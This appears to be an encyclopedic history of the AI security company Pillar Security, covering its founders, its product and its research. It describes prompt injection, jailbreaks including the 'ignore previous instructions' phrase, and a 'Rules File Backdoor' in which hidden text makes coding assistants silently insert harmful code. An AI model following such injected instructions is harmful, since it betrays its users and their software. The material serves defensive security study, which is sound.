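# Pillar Security: its founders, founding and early history

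## The founders and the founding in Tel Aviv in 2023

Pillar Security is an Israeli cybersecurity company that sells software to protect applications built on AI models. Dor Sarig and Ziv Karliner founded it in Tel Aviv in October 2023. On November 9, 2026, they announced on Pillar Security's blog that Vanta would acquire the company. Vanta is a US company whose software helps businesses show that they meet security standards.

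### What there is to protect

Most of these applications use a large language model (LLM), an AI model that takes in text and produces text, such as those behind chatbots and coding assistants. An LLM application is software that sends users' input and other data to an LLM and uses its output. For example, an online shop could use one to answer customers' emails. The program combines the shop's instructions (be polite, never refund more than $50), the order record and the customer's email into one text, sends it to the model and emails back whatever the model writes. If the shop also lets the model decide when to issue a refund or contact the warehouse, the program is an AI agent, meaning an LLM application that chooses and carries out actions.

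Application security, the practice of finding and fixing weaknesses in software before and after release, is much older than LLM applications, which have introduced new kinds of attack. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to ignore the limits its developer set, for example a request for dangerous instructions disguised as a scene from a novel. Prompt injection is an attack that gets a model to treat text it received as data as an instruction. For example, a customer could write in an email to the shop that the refund limit no longer applies and that the assistant should pay out $500. The shop wants the model to answer the email, but its instructions and the email reach the model as a single stretch of text, and the model may follow the wrong part. A program that can only write replies would then send an embarrassing email, while an agent may pay out the $500. The attacker does not have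 to be a customer, since an agent that reads web pages can pick up instructions that a stranger has hidden in one of them.

Two of the usual defenses come up throughout Pillar's history. Red teaming means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. A guardrail is a check on what goes into or comes out of a model while it runs, which can block or alter it. The shop might use one to hold back any reply that contains another customer's address. Pillar's platform includes both simulated red-team attacks and guardrails, according to CTech's *Pillar Security raises $9M in Seed funding to tackle AI-specific cyber threats*, an article on the company's public launch in April 2025. Until then Pillar had worked in stealth, the period in which a startup works without publicly announcing its product or funding. It came out together with news of its seed round, a startup's first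 substantial sale of shares to investors. (The next such sale is usually called Series A.)

### Dor Sarig

Sarig, who was chief executive at the launch, had worked in product management and in offensive security, which studies systems by attacking them. *Securing Software in the Intelligence Age*, Pillar Security's own profile of its founders, credits Sarig with over a decade of experience and lists Israel's Ministry of Defense, Perimeter 81 and Cymulate as employers. It does not give dates or indicate which of the two companies came first.

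Sources disagree about Sarig's government job. *Cyber Startup Pillar Security Raises $9M in Seed Funding to Defend AI*, posted on the publishing site HackerNoon by an account named seedfunding (2025), described Sarig as a specialist who had worked for the Office of the Prime Minister of Israel. The ministry and the Prime Minister's office are separate, so Sarig may have worked for both, or one description may be imprecise. The company's version deserves somewhat more weight because Sarig could have corrected it, but nothing settles the matter. Neither account gives a unit, a job title or a year.

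Perimeter 81, which is easier to date, sold network security as a cloud service. Employees connect to their employer's systems through the provider's network, which checks who they are and filters the traffic. Some time after the middle of 2022, the company added a feature that blocks malware in downloads and web pages, and presented it as a response to the spread of cloud services and remote work. Perimeter 81 is now part of the security company Check Point, which still has a staff profile titled *Dor Sarig*. *Dor Sarig* gives the job title as product manager and mentions more than ten years of leading offensive and defensive security work. The specialties it lists are more commercial than technical, and include product management and market research as well as threat analysis.

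The profile links to one article by Sarig, on "zero trust" and defending managed service providers, the firms that run computer systems for other businesses. Zero trust is the principle that a network should verify every user and device instead of trusting whatever is already inside. The live page dates the article September 30, 2024, when Sarig had been running Pillar for almost a year, but a test copy of the page, also on a Check Point address, dates it August 31, 2022. The earlier date fits the rest of Sarig's career far better, and the later one was probably added when the website moved. Sarig was therefore very likely at Perimeter 81 by the summer of 2022. If the profile is about as old as the article, Sarig's career in security began around 2012 or earlier.

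Cymulate's business is closer to what Pillar later did. It sells breach and attack simulation software. According to a sales document from Tenable, a security company whose product works alongside Cymulate's, the software launches imitation attacks on a customer's own systems, including copies of new real-world attacks. It looks for paths an intruder could follow through the organization and advises on what to repair. The platform combines the results with a list of known vulnerabilities from Tenable. A large company usually has more known weaknesses than it can fix, and the simulated attacks help to show which of them matter. Cymulate reports more than 500 customers.

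Much of this carries over to LLM applications. A tool for testing the shop's assistant would send it many jailbreaks and injected instructions, record which worked and report the results to the owner. The attacks are written in ordinary language and the target is a model, but Cymulate's customers would recognize the routine of attacking, recording and repairing.

### Ziv Karliner

Karliner, the chief technology officer at the launch, had a background in research. According to Pillar's profile, he has more than a decade of experience, which began in what the company calls the Israeli intelligence forces and continued at IBM Trusteer and Aqua Security. The HackerNoon article also mentions his work in intelligence and at IBM. As with Sarig, neither account gives dates, and neither names the intelligence unit.

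IBM Trusteer works on financial cybercrime, mainly malware used to steal from people's online bank accounts. A post by Maor (2013) on IBM's security blog describes an example of this work, though the post is not Karliner's own and may predate Karliner's time there. The Trusteer research team had found a new variant of Zeus, a family of banking malware, attacking banks in Eastern Europe. It inserted its own code into web pages (HTML injection) and secretly manipulated and carried out transactions on the victim's behalf. The money went to a fixed set of "mule" accounts, whose holders pass stolen funds along. Maor also cited an observation by another IBM researcher, Amit Klein, that as organizations installed advanced malware detection, malware writers dropped some of their newest techniques and returned to methods abandoned years before.

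Fraud of this type is hard to detect because the bank receives a properly formed order from a customer who has properly logged in but never meant to give it. A hijacked AI agent creates a similar difficulty. When an injected instruction leads the shop's agent to pay a refund, the payment comes from a program that is authorized to make payments. Karliner may or may not have had this parallel in mind in 2023, but experience with this kind of fraud would have been useful for dealing with hijacked agents.

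Aqua Security protects cloud native applications, which are designed from the start to run in cloud data centers. In December 2021 the company announced that it had bought Argon, a specialist in software supply chain security (Aqua Security, 2021). A program's supply chain is everything that goes into it before it reaches users, including components that other people wrote, the tools that assemble them, and the automated systems that test and release the result. An attacker who tampers with any of these can reach all of the program's users at once. With Argon, Aqua could protect software at every stage from writing the code to running it. Karliner's biographies list supply chain security among his fields, but they do not connect him with Argon or any particular Aqua product.

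This part of Karliner's background has a fairly direct counterpart at Pillar. An LLM application also depends on things made elsewhere, such as a model that another company trained or a dataset downloaded from the internet. Wrobel reported in *Israeli startup nabs funds to build defense layer against evolving AI cyber threats*, for The Times of Israel, that Pillar's platform maps a customer's models, datasets, prompts, frameworks and notebooks (documents in which data scientists write and run code). Supply chain tools make much the same kind of inventory for conventional software.

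A speaker biography from OWASP, an application security nonprofit, goes further than the company's profile. It credits Karliner with leading both research and engineering in application security, cloud security, financial cybercrime and software supply chain security. This is hard to check from the outside because searches turn up no papers or talks under Karliner's name from the IBM or Aqua years. Their absence is not unusual, since much research on commercial security products goes into the product or appears under the company's name, but it means the description rests on biographies, which speakers normally supply themselves.

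The same caution applies to the neat fit between the founders' careers and their product, because companies write these profiles after they know what they are selling and choose details to match. None of the profiles mentions any work on AI before Pillar. Sarig and Karliner were security specialists who moved into AI, and their company treats AI models as one more kind of software to secure, though the founders would argue that it is a very different kind.

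### October 2023

Wrobel and CTech both date the founding to October 2023, but they are probably not independent sources. Their articles appeared at the time of the launch and contain nearly identical statements from Sarig, which suggests that both reporters worked from the same press release. Startupim's *Pillar Security*, an entry in a database of Israeli startups, also gives 2023 as the founding year and lists company registration number 516871324. Refresh Miami, a local technology site that interviewed Sarig some time after the launch, reported that the founders started building Pillar in late 2023.

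The exception is Naraine, who wrote in *Pillar Security Banks $9M for AI Security Guardrails*, an article about the same funding for the trade publication SecurityWeek, that Sarig and Karliner had founded the company "last October". In April 2025 that would ordinarily mean October 2024, which cannot be right. Startupim lists a CTech article about Pillar from July 21, 2024, and by October 8, 2024 the company was publishing findings on attacks against AI applications, which a company founded that month would hardly have had ready. Naraine most likely meant October 2023. The year is therefore well supported, but the month depends mainly on the company's own statements.

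Pillar started in the same month that Hamas attacked Israel, on October 7, 2023, and the war in Gaza followed. According to Refresh Miami, the company began "during a turbulent period in Israel that slowed its earliest momentum". The article does not name the war, but the dates leave little doubt that the reporter meant it. The words are the reporter's, though they presumably reflect what Sarig said in the interview. The war disrupted Israeli companies in several ways, including the call-up of employees for reserve duty, and the article does not specify which of these affected Pillar.

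In 2024 the team began to hire and to work closely with customers on what AI security should mean in practice, which suggests that the company was little more than its two founders for the first few months. It was still small when it left stealth. Wrobel put the staff at ten in April 2025, a year and a half after the founding. That number is weak evidence of a wartime delay, since many startups stay about that size until they announce their first large investment.

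### Tel Aviv and Miami

Reports from the time of the launch all place Pillar in Tel Aviv, and Startupim lists the city as its only location. By the time Refresh Miami interviewed Sarig, Pillar had around 20 employees across Israel and North America, and Sarig had moved from Israel to Miami with his family the year before. The undated interview mentions the seed money, which Pillar announced in April 2025, and describes the company as preparing for a Series A. It must therefore date from between that announcement and the Vanta agreement of November 2026, which puts Sarig's move in 2024 or 2025.

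It is less certain that Pillar had an office in Miami. Sarig told Refresh Miami, "We want to build a real hub here," and praised the city's supply of AI talent, but the quote describes a plan more than what the company already had there. The article presents Miami as Sarig's long-term base and mentions neither an address nor a local team.

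## Why the founders thought AI applications needed new security tools

Sarig and Karliner founded Pillar on the view that AI models change software too much for the existing application security tools to protect it. They put the case most compactly on April 16, 2025, when Sarig and Karliner (2025), in *Pillar Security Raises $9M to Help Companies Build and Run Secure AI*, announced their seed round. As premises and a conclusion, it runs roughly like this:

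1. "Data is executable." Any text that reaches the model can act as an instruction.
2. "Software has agency." An AI application chooses its own actions.
3. Existing security tools assume software that follows fixed, predictable rules.

Therefore AI applications need a security layer of their own, from development through to live use.

The founders did not number their points this way, and they added the principle that security has to be built in from the beginning. Both slogans are still in Pillar Security's mission statement. They first appeared together in April 2025, but Sarig had already published most of the ideas behind them in 2024 articles.

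### Text that acts as an instruction

Suppose the online shop's assistant can also read attachments. A customer uploads the manual for a coffee machine and asks how to descale it. Somebody has added the line "Answer all questions in rhyme" to the manual as a joke. As with the customer emails in the earlier example, the model receives the manual and the shop's instructions as a single text, so it may well answer in rhyme. The shop's program has no bug in the usual sense, because the shop wanted the model to use the manual.

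This looks like SQL injection, a much older attack on databases. SQL is the language programs use to give commands to a database. A carelessly written program pastes a visitor's form entry into a command, so a visitor who enters a fragment of SQL instead of a name can change what the command does. A parameterized query prevents this. The program sends the database a command with a blank in it and supplies the visitor's text separately to fill the blank. Because the command is already set, the database treats the text as a value, whatever it contains.

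LLMs have no such cure. In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explained why in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. A model processes instructions and data in the same way, by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far. Developers can mark where the manual begins and ends, train the model to give priority to the shop's instructions, or scan for suspicious text. All of these help, but the model still has no built-in distinction between instructions and data. David C concluded that there may never be a full fix for prompt injection like the one for SQL injection.

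That makes the first premise the best supported of the three, though the slogan is imprecise. SQL injection already let data run as an instruction, but it has a fix, and the AI version does not. "Executable" also suggests too much certainty, because a database runs every valid command it receives, while a model may follow the line in the manual one time and ignore it the next.

Sarig had made both points before the slogan existed. In *Safeguarding the Future*, published in May 2024, Sarig warned that attackers could put instructions into input fields and files even where an application had no internet access, and that an attack blocked one day might work the next. The article presents these as lessons from protecting more than 1,000 applications "over the past year", but Pillar was then about seven months old, so the wording is best not taken too literally. *GenAI tools in the workplace*,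 another article by Sarig from that year, described web pages and uploaded documents with hidden instructions that make a chatbot leak a user's conversations.

### From chatbots to agents

The second premise took longer to develop. In the summer of 2024 Sarig was still writing mostly about chatbots, which can embarrass a company but do little else. Sarig, in *From data breaches to legal liabilities*, an opinion piece that CTech, the English-language technology site of the Israeli newspaper Calcalist, published on July 22, 2024, went through four cases:

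- Air Canada's chatbot promised a customer a retroactive bereavement discount that the airline did not offer. A small claims ruling ordered the airline to pay $812.
- A customer told a Chevrolet dealership's chatbot to agree with everything, then got it to "sell" a $58,195 car for $1.
- Expedia's travel assistant wrote computer code when a user asked for it.
- A meal planner from the New Zealand supermarket chain Pak 'n' Save suggested recipes with poisonous ingredients.

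Sarig compared adopting AI to opening a black box and called for security throughout an AI system's life. The cases only partly support this. By Sarig's account, nobody attacked Air Canada's chatbot; it got the policy wrong. Pak 'n' Save's developers also used a traditional fix, replacing the field where users could type any ingredient with a list of common groceries.

The Chevrolet case is closer to the founders' argument because the customer's message replaced the dealer's instructions, though the chatbot could still only write replies. According to Latio's *LLM Security Architecture*, an analyst newsletter, a basic setup that passes a user's prompt to a model carries very little risk, but the risk grows once the application stores material and uses it again.

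By November the emphasis had changed. *From Rules to Guardrails* (Sarig, 2024) contrasted a shop's fixed menu, where designers can map and test every click, with an assistant to which customers can say anything. Sarig wrote that such an assistant needs agency, "the capacity to act independently and make its own choices", within set limits. This example was still a conversation, but eight months later *From Shift Left to Shift Up* (Sarig, 2025) described agents that approve financial transactions and set up their own cloud resources. "All security controls were built to protect humans," Sarig told Refresh Miami, and asked what happens when an agent is the operator. In 2026 the headline on the company's home page, *Securing the Agentic Workforce* (Pillar Security), mentioned agents.

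Agents make the argument more urgent, but developers decide how much agency a program has. A model only produces text. The program around it turns some of that text into actions and can block the rest. Older security methods therefore remain useful, as one of Sarig's own examples shows. In *Revolutionizing Cybersecurity*, Sarig (2024) imagined a shop chatbot that was allowed to grant discounts of up to 15%, until an attacker manipulated it into granting 100%. The article's remedies include least privilege, which means giving each part of a system only the access it needs. If the discount function itself rejected anything above 15%, the attack would fail no matter what the model wrote.

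David C recommends safeguards of this kind, which do not depend on a model, and repeats a rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When an LLM processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. An agent that reads email from strangers should therefore have only the tools its owner would let a stranger use.

The rule is hard to apply when an agent's job requires it to both read untrusted text and take consequential actions. A refund agent, for example, has to read customers' complaints and pay refunds. A $50 limit caps each loss, but it does not help the agent tell an honest complaint from an injected instruction. Isolating the agent from other systems stops it from reaching the payroll if it is hijacked, but it can still misuse whatever its job requires it to reach. David C accepts that some risk will remain, and advises against using LLMs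 in systems that cannot tolerate it.

### What the older tools look for

The founders named four kinds of existing tool, by the initials that security teams use.

| Tool | What it looks for | What it misses in an LLM application |
|---|---|---|
| Code scanner (SAST) | Risky patterns in source code, such as a form field that feeds straight into a database command | The line of code that sends a customer's document to the model is correct, so there is nothing to flag |
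| Test of the running application (DAST) | Signs of known flaws in the responses to hostile input, such as a database error | A fluent reply that promises a false refund looks like a normal response, and the next run may produce a different one |
| Dependency check (SCA) | Outside components with known vulnerabilities | A model trained on tampered data usually has no entry in a vulnerability list |
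| Web application firewall (WAF) | Traces of known attacks in incoming web traffic | An injected instruction can be a polite English sentence, or sit in a page that the agent fetches itself |

These gaps are real. They exist because the tools depend on somebody describing a fault in advance, as a pattern in code, a version number or a telltale response, and nobody can list all the sentences that might mislead a model. "Predictable rules" does not describe this cause very well, since ordinary software can be unpredictable too.

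In *From Shift Left to Shift Up*, Sarig imagined several banks jointly training a fraud detection model that also uses another company's market news feed. An attacker breaks into the feed and inserts false signals over several weeks, until the model treats transfers from certain shell accounts as low-risk. The banks' code and infrastructure remain sound, and Sarig wrote that no traditional security tool would catch the attack. That is probably true of the four tools above, but the banks could still notice the attack by regularly testing the model on known cases of money laundering, which they might do for reasons unrelated to hackers.

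An LLM application is also largely ordinary code, with bugs that older tools can find. Sarig agreed, calling the value of checking code before release "undeniable" in the same article. His position on older methods moved back and forth. In February 2024, *LLM Jailbreaking* (Sarig, 2024) compared jailbreaks to privilege escalation, in which an intruder gains more access than the system granted, and concluded that defenders could draw on existing cybersecurity frameworks. Two months later, *LLMs Are An Essential Kernel Process Of A New Operating System* (Sarig, 2024) called AI a new platform that "requires new security controls". (That text may be older than its date, because it mentions a dispute, still unfolding, inside a company over AI's dangers and the rush to market, which sounds like OpenAI's leadership crisis of November 2023.) In July 2024, Sarig described the traditional model of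 how an attack unfolds as still relevant but in need of significant changes.

The April 2025 funding announcement had the fewest caveats of these texts. It said the older tools had served well for predictable software, but of AI it said, "The old maps just don't work in this new territory." Because a launch post has to justify a new company, the more careful articles are probably a better guide to what Sarig thought.

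### A new discipline or new tools

The launch coverage took the strong version further. SiliconANGLE's *Pillar Security raises $9M to address growing AI-specific security risks* (2025) quoted Sarig as saying that AI "introduces an entirely new lifecycle" for building software. It also quoted Elias Manousos of Shield Capital, which led the investment, on the need for "more than incremental improvements". (The article gives Miami as the company's headquarters and Tel Aviv as a place of operations, unlike the launch reports that mention only Tel Aviv.)

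Government agencies have since taken a different view. On May 1, 2026, six agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom released joint guidance on AI agents, according to the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026). In the version from ASD's ACSC, Australia's national cyber security centre, the agencies advise organizations to handle AI security within their existing frameworks rather than as a separate discipline. They reason that AI systems run on ordinary hardware and networks and face many of the same threats as other software. CyberScoop's *US government, allies publish guidance on how to safely deploy AI agents* reported the advice to use existing frameworks as the agencies' central message.

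Yet the same guidance acknowledges that the tools for securing agents have gaps and that standards are immature. Its recommendations include filters for prompt injection, red teaming, several layers of guardrails and a registry of trusted agents, much of which Pillar sells. The agencies also advise using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks.

So the argument supports a weaker version of the founders' conclusion, that AI applications need some new tools in addition to the old ones. Pillar Security's *Redefining Security Roles for the AI Era* describes security engineers' work in a similar way, adding guardrails to web firewalls and other established tools. The argument doesn't show that one company should supply everything. The founders' case for a single platform depends on a further claim, that each part works better when it has information from the others.

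### How the argument became a product

The main parts of the product predate the slogans. In May 2024 Sarig was already describing a platform that gave customers an overview of their AI projects, ran automated stress tests and put guardrails around live applications. At OODAcon, a technology and security conference, he named visibility, guardrails and continuous testing as the three components of AI security, according to OODA Loop's *Dor Sarig on Securing AI Systems*.

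The platform first inventories a customer's AI components by connecting to code repositories, cloud services and employees' computers. Sarig told Refresh Miami that in a trial at a Fortune 300 company, Pillar scanned more than 30,000 repositories and found 8,000 AI models and 400 AI systems that the security team had not known about.

Sarig did not name the company, and the story comes from a sales trial. It is also unclear what counted as a model, so the 8,000 could include many copies, abandoned experiments and files that no live application uses. The 400 systems are probably the more meaningful figure. Still, it is easy to believe that a company with 30,000 repositories had lost track of its AI. Security teams have long struggled to keep track of software that other departments install, so the example supports the case for an inventory even without the claims about executable data or agency.

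Red teaming comes next. *Pillar Security AI Security Platform* (2025), an article contributed to The Hacker News by a business partner of the site and therefore favorable, describes attacks tailored to each application, such as testing whether an agent will pay unauthorized refunds or leak private data. The platform tests the tools connected to a model as well as the model itself, because a series of individually harmless actions can add up to a theft. To test a product whose code the customer cannot see, such as another company's chatbot, Pillar needs only a web address and login details.

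The results then help to set the guardrails. If the red team found that the shop's assistant paid refunds because of text in an attachment, the guardrail for that assistant could check for refunds that follow an upload. Another customer's assistant, which can't make payments, would get different settings. Pillar also adjusts the guardrails using live traffic and its own data on attacks. This feedback is the most distinctive part of the design, and it is sensible because a general filter doesn't account for what a particular shop allows. But Pillar's descriptions give no figures for how much the feedback improves protection.

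The founding argument also raises a problem for Pillar's own guardrails. Its early detection tools were themselves models, so they could misread language just like the models they protected. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes tests with an automated attacker that learned from the defender's responses. Defenses that relied on the model to protect itself all eventually failed, while a check on its replies in ordinary application code held. This partly supports Pillar's approach, since Sarig had argued in 2024 for a layer outside the model. However, *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) counts separate guardrail models among the defenses that give no guarantee against an attacker who adapts, though it finds them useful as one layer among several.

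David C advises buyers to be wary of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection, and to prefer sellers who understand how their product reduces the risk. By that standard, Pillar has sometimes promised too much, as when Sarig wrote in July 2025 that its guardrails "prevent threats like prompt injection and data leakage as they happen".

Other parts of the platform rely less on recognizing bad text. The Hacker News article describes a sandbox that isolates agents from important systems and sensitive data. By 2026, Pillar Security's *One Platform to Secure your AI Stack* also advertised checks for agents with excessive permissions, checks for actions that lack human approval, and lists of the outside tools that agents may use. RedGraph, another feature, maps how an attack could travel through a customer's systems, such as from a product review to a search tool and then to a database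 of personal information. These are largely the established methods that the government agencies recommend, applied to agents.

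## First research and the public launch, 2024 to April 2025

Pillar was hiring people to sell its product well before the official launch. Hadar Yakir became head of marketing in August 2024 after five years at the security company Cybereason, according to the profile *Hadar Yakir* in The Org, a directory of company staff. By October, Pillar also had a chief revenue officer, Jason Harrison, who commented publicly on the company's first large piece of research.

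### The State of Attacks on GenAI

Pillar Security's *The State of Attacks on GenAI* is a report on how people attack applications built on generative AI ("GenAI"). It draws on telemetry, the usage data that software records and sends back automatically, from more than 2,000 LLM applications during 2024. Security Boulevard's *Attacks on GenAI Models Can Take Seconds, Often Succeed* (2024) gave the period as three months. In an October 9 blog post introducing the report, also titled *The State of Attacks on GenAI*, Sarig (2024) called it the industry's first comprehensive analysis of real-world data.

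Sarig did not identify the applications or their owners in the post. Pillar's customers presumably supplied part of the data, since a guardrail has to read the traffic it checks. But 2,000 applications is a lot for a year-old company that had about ten employees the following spring. In April 2025 Sarig and Karliner wrote that they had developed their collection of attack data with "ecosystem partners", so some of the telemetry may have come through other companies.

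These were the main findings:

- 20% of jailbreak attempts got past an application's guardrails. (The founders later wrote "nearly 20%".)
- An attack took 42 seconds and five interactions on average. The shortest lasted four seconds.
- 90% of successful attacks leaked sensitive data.

A jailbreak therefore counted as successful if it got past the guardrails. Sarig's post does not explain how Pillar identified attacks or what counted as success for other kinds. According to the report, some attackers acted out of curiosity or mischief, so the figures could include both thieves and bored customers trying to make the online shop's assistant swear.

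Pillar's published figures don't determine what share of jailbreak attempts leaked sensitive data. The 20% success rate refers to jailbreak attempts, while the 90% leak rate refers to "successful attacks", which might include prompt injections that involved no jailbreak. If the 90% applies to jailbreaks alone, about 20 of every 100 attempts would succeed and 18 would leak data, or 18%. Suppose instead that there were also 100 injections, of which 60 succeeded, and all 60 leaked data. At 90%, the 80 successful attacks would produce 72 leaks, but only 12 would come from jailbreaks, so 12% of jailbreak attempts would have leaked data.

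The meaning of the 20% success rate also depends on what counts as an attempt. If each message is an attempt with a 20% chance of success, an attacker needs five messages on average, which is the number Pillar reported, so the two figures could be the same finding. The guardrails would then be weaker than the 20% rate suggests, because an attacker who sent ten messages would get through about 89% of the time, and Sarig wrote that attackers often tried dozens of times. If an attempt is a whole conversation, the guardrails stopped the attacker in four out of five conversations.

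Five interactions in 42 seconds is about eight seconds each, including the model's reply. Many attackers were probably pasting in ready-made text or using a program, and Sarig mentioned tools that produce attacks in bulk. The 42 seconds presumably exclude the attacker's preparation time.

How alarming the 90% figure is depends largely on what was leaked. In its abstract, Pillar Security's *The State of Attacks on GenAI* names prompt leaking, which means getting an application to reveal its own instructions, as the main way that successful attacks exposed sensitive information. At the online shop, an attacker might learn that the assistant can refund up to $50. That is useful to a fraudster, and some companies put real secrets in their instructions, but leaking a refund limit is much less serious than leaking customers' addresses.

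Customer support applications received 25% of the attacks, more than any other type, which Pillar attributed to their widespread use. They also made up 57.6% of the applications studied, according to *State of Attacks on GenAI* (2024), a blog summary of a trade press article. If that figure is right, the other types received about four times as many attacks per application.

### What the figures can show

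Data from live applications shows what attackers actually try, whereas laboratory tests show only what an attack can do. The three most popular jailbreaks in Pillar's data were crude. Attackers told the model to ignore its previous instructions, repeated a demand forcefully, or encoded a forbidden request so that filters would not recognize it. Methods like these got through, so many companies had evidently put poorly protected applications online.

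The percentages are weaker evidence. The sample consisted of applications whose traffic Pillar could see. Their owners may have been more careful about security than most, or may have sought help because they faced greater risks. If Pillar's own software identified the attacks, the figures exclude any it missed. Attacks subtle enough to escape detection are probably also more likely to succeed, so the true success rate could be higher. Harmless messages that the software mistook for attacks could distort the rate in either direction. Pillar also had an interest in the result, and Harrison's statement on the findings urged organizations to "invest in AI security solutions".

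The 20% figure is hard to check against other research. *SoK* (2025), a survey of the field, reports that studies of jailbreaks and defenses use different and often incompatible definitions, datasets and measures. Gartner (2025), a research and advisory company, found that 32% of the organizations it surveyed had experienced an attack on an AI application through its prompt in the previous 12 months. This supports Pillar's view that such attacks were becoming common, but it gives no success rate.

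The numbers nevertheless spread widely. ReversingLabs, a software security company, published outside practitioners' comments on the report. The practitioners gave sensible advice, such as limiting what data an LLM agent can reach, but did not test the figures. IBM's explainer *AI jailbreak* cited the 20%, the 42 seconds and the five interactions as the results of "a recent study" to support a claim that jailbreak success rates were rising, which a single measurement cannot show.

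These figures are now out of date. In Pillar's data, attackers most often targeted OpenAI's GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 3, which newer models have long since overtaken. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the AI safety organization FAR.AI, shows how quickly such results can become outdated. The speaker's team had broken every model they tried, but one took about ten minutes and another, released six months later, took more than seven hours.

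### The Rules File Backdoor

Pillar's next major finding concerned coding assistants, AI tools that write and edit software at a developer's request. On March 18, 2025, *New Vulnerability in GitHub Copilot and Cursor* (Karliner, 2025) described a weakness in two of the most popular assistants. GitHub, which makes Copilot, also runs a website where developers store and share code.

Both assistants read settings files known as rules files. SC Media's *How AI coding assistants could be compromised via rules file* explained that a rules file might tell the assistant to follow certain coding practices or to answer in a particular language. Teams share these files, and developers download them from public collections, usually without much checking. Karliner's team showed that someone could hide instructions in a rules file that the model would read but a person viewing the file would not see. The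 assistant could then add harmful code to a project without mentioning it. Pillar named the technique the "Rules File Backdoor". It illustrates the founders' claim that data had become executable. Karliner's post describes only Pillar's own demonstrations, not any use by criminals.

Neither Cursor nor GitHub accepted responsibility at first. Pillar reported its findings to Cursor on February 26. Cursor replied on March 6 that the risk was the users' responsibility, and it kept that position after Pillar sent more details. Pillar reported the findings to GitHub on March 12, and GitHub answered the same day that users are responsible for reviewing the suggestions they accept from Copilot. Pillar published its findings on March 18.

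The companies were partly right, because the attack works only if a tampered file gets into the project, and a careful review of the finished code could catch the result. But people can't review text they can't see, and Karliner reported that the hidden characters were also invisible on the GitHub pages where developers approve changes.

On May 1, GitHub (2025) announced that its website would display a warning on files containing hidden text. The notice referred readers to Pillar's research and to an older article on invisible text, which Karliner had also cited. So the method of hiding text was already known, and Pillar's contribution was to show what it could do in a rules file. The warning does not stop an assistant from following a visible harmful instruction in a file that nobody reads.

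The finding brought Pillar attention because it affected tools that many developers used every day and the danger was easy to understand. The trade press covered it, and so did a monitor of AI incidents and hazards run by the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries. The OECD entry, *Invisible 'Rules File Backdoor' Threatens AI Code Assistants* (2025), is modest recognition, since its summary is AI-generated and does not represent the organization's official views. GitHub's notice is stronger recognition, because GitHub had initially turned Pillar away and was now directing its own users to Pillar's work.

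At the launch four weeks after publication, Sarig and Karliner said the discovery came from research "fueled by" their data on attacks. But according to Karliner's original post, the researchers found the weakness while investigating how development teams share settings for AI tools, which would not have required data from live applications.

### The $9 million seed round

On April 16, 2025, Pillar announced a $9 million seed round led by Shield Capital, with Golden Ventures, Ground Up Ventures and individual investors also taking part. In its press release, Pillar Security (2025) said it would spend the money on research and development and on bringing the product to market. The release does not give the company's valuation or each investor's share. Ground Up's share was probably small, since Startupim's *Ground Up Ventures* puts the firm's typical investment at $250,000 to $500,000, which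 would be at most about 6% of the round.

Shield Capital is a US venture capital firm with close ties to the military and the intelligence agencies. Philip Bilden and Raj Shah founded it to invest in artificial intelligence, autonomy, cybersecurity and space, according to its launch announcement. Wrobel, reporting on the round, noted that Dan Caine, whom President Trump had recently chosen as chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, was a partner there. Shield Capital had announced him as a venture partner, which usually means an adviser who helps find and support investments. None of the launch reports connects Caine with the decision to back Pillar.

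Elias Manousos, a venture partner, led the investment for Shield. He had co-founded and run RiskIQ, a security company that Microsoft bought, according to Shield Capital's *Elias (Lou) Manousos*. At Microsoft, he became a corporate vice president responsible for threat intelligence (information about attackers and their methods) and for an AI assistant for security teams.

Manousos called for more than incremental improvements and argued in the press release that businesses were deploying more AI agents, which gave attackers more targets. Manousos also praised the team's expertise and its "holistic security vision" of a single platform. As an investor, Manousos had an interest in praising the company, but also knew the field well. That background suited one of the founders' main ambitions, which was to build a shared source of intelligence on AI attacks. The founders compared it to VirusTotal,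 a service that checks suspicious files against many antivirus programs.

The other two firms gave somewhat different reasons. Nick Chen of Golden Ventures said that companies could expand their use of AI only if security and compliance kept pace. Navot Volk of Ground Up Ventures emphasized the range of threats, including tampered training data and supply-chain attacks. Naraine more bluntly described the investors as betting that large companies would spend heavily to replace security tools that might struggle with AI.

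To show that the need was urgent, the press release cited a Deloitte survey of 1,200 cybersecurity leaders. Two in five organizations had already had a security or privacy incident related to AI, and one in four of those incidents was malicious, so roughly one organization in ten had faced a malicious incident. The founders' launch post gave the two-in-five figure but left out the share that was malicious, which makes the threat from attackers look larger.

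### Customers, data and staff at the launch

Pillar named three customers: Similarweb, which measures website traffic; Eleos Health, which makes AI software for behavioral health providers; and AvidXchange, which automates companies' bill payments. Pillar also mentioned Fortune 500 companies in its press release but did not name them. Only Similarweb gave a testimonial. Its security chief, Tomer Maman, said the company had dozens of AI projects in development and valued how Pillar's red teaming informed its guardrails. His account supports the product's central idea, though Pillar chose to quote him. Pillar did not say in the announcement how much any of the three customers used the platform or paid for it, and Startupim still listed the product as in beta.

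In the press release, Pillar also claimed that it had analyzed more than 50 million interactions with AI applications and built the industry's largest feed of intelligence on AI threats. The total is plausible, since it would average 25,000 interactions for each of 2,000 applications, and a busy customer service chatbot could reach that within weeks. The release did not specify how many of the 50 million were attacks, and most were presumably ordinary use. It also included no comparison with competitors to support "largest".

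Sources disagree about how many people worked at Pillar. Wrobel reported that it planned to triple its staff from 10 to 30 by the end of 2025, while Startupim's directory entry, last updated on the day of the launch, gave an exact count of 25. The directory may have included contractors or advisers. Ten is more likely to be the number of employees, because growing from 25 to 30 would have been a modest goal for a company with $9 million to spend.

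### Leaving stealth

Pillar was already publicly visible before the funding, although CTech reported that it had "emerged from stealth" with the round. Pillar's press release and the founders' launch post do not use that phrase. A page on Pillar Security's website lists a blog post by Sarig from April 2024. That July, CTech published an opinion piece on chatbots by Sarig, signed as Pillar's co-founder and chief executive. The October post about the attack report also described the product.

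The $9 million was Pillar's first announced funding. Pillar's work had been public for a year, but its investors were not publicly known until the launch. The launch was also the formal debut of the platform, which Wrobel described as launching that day.

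## Growth after the launch and the agreed sale to Vanta

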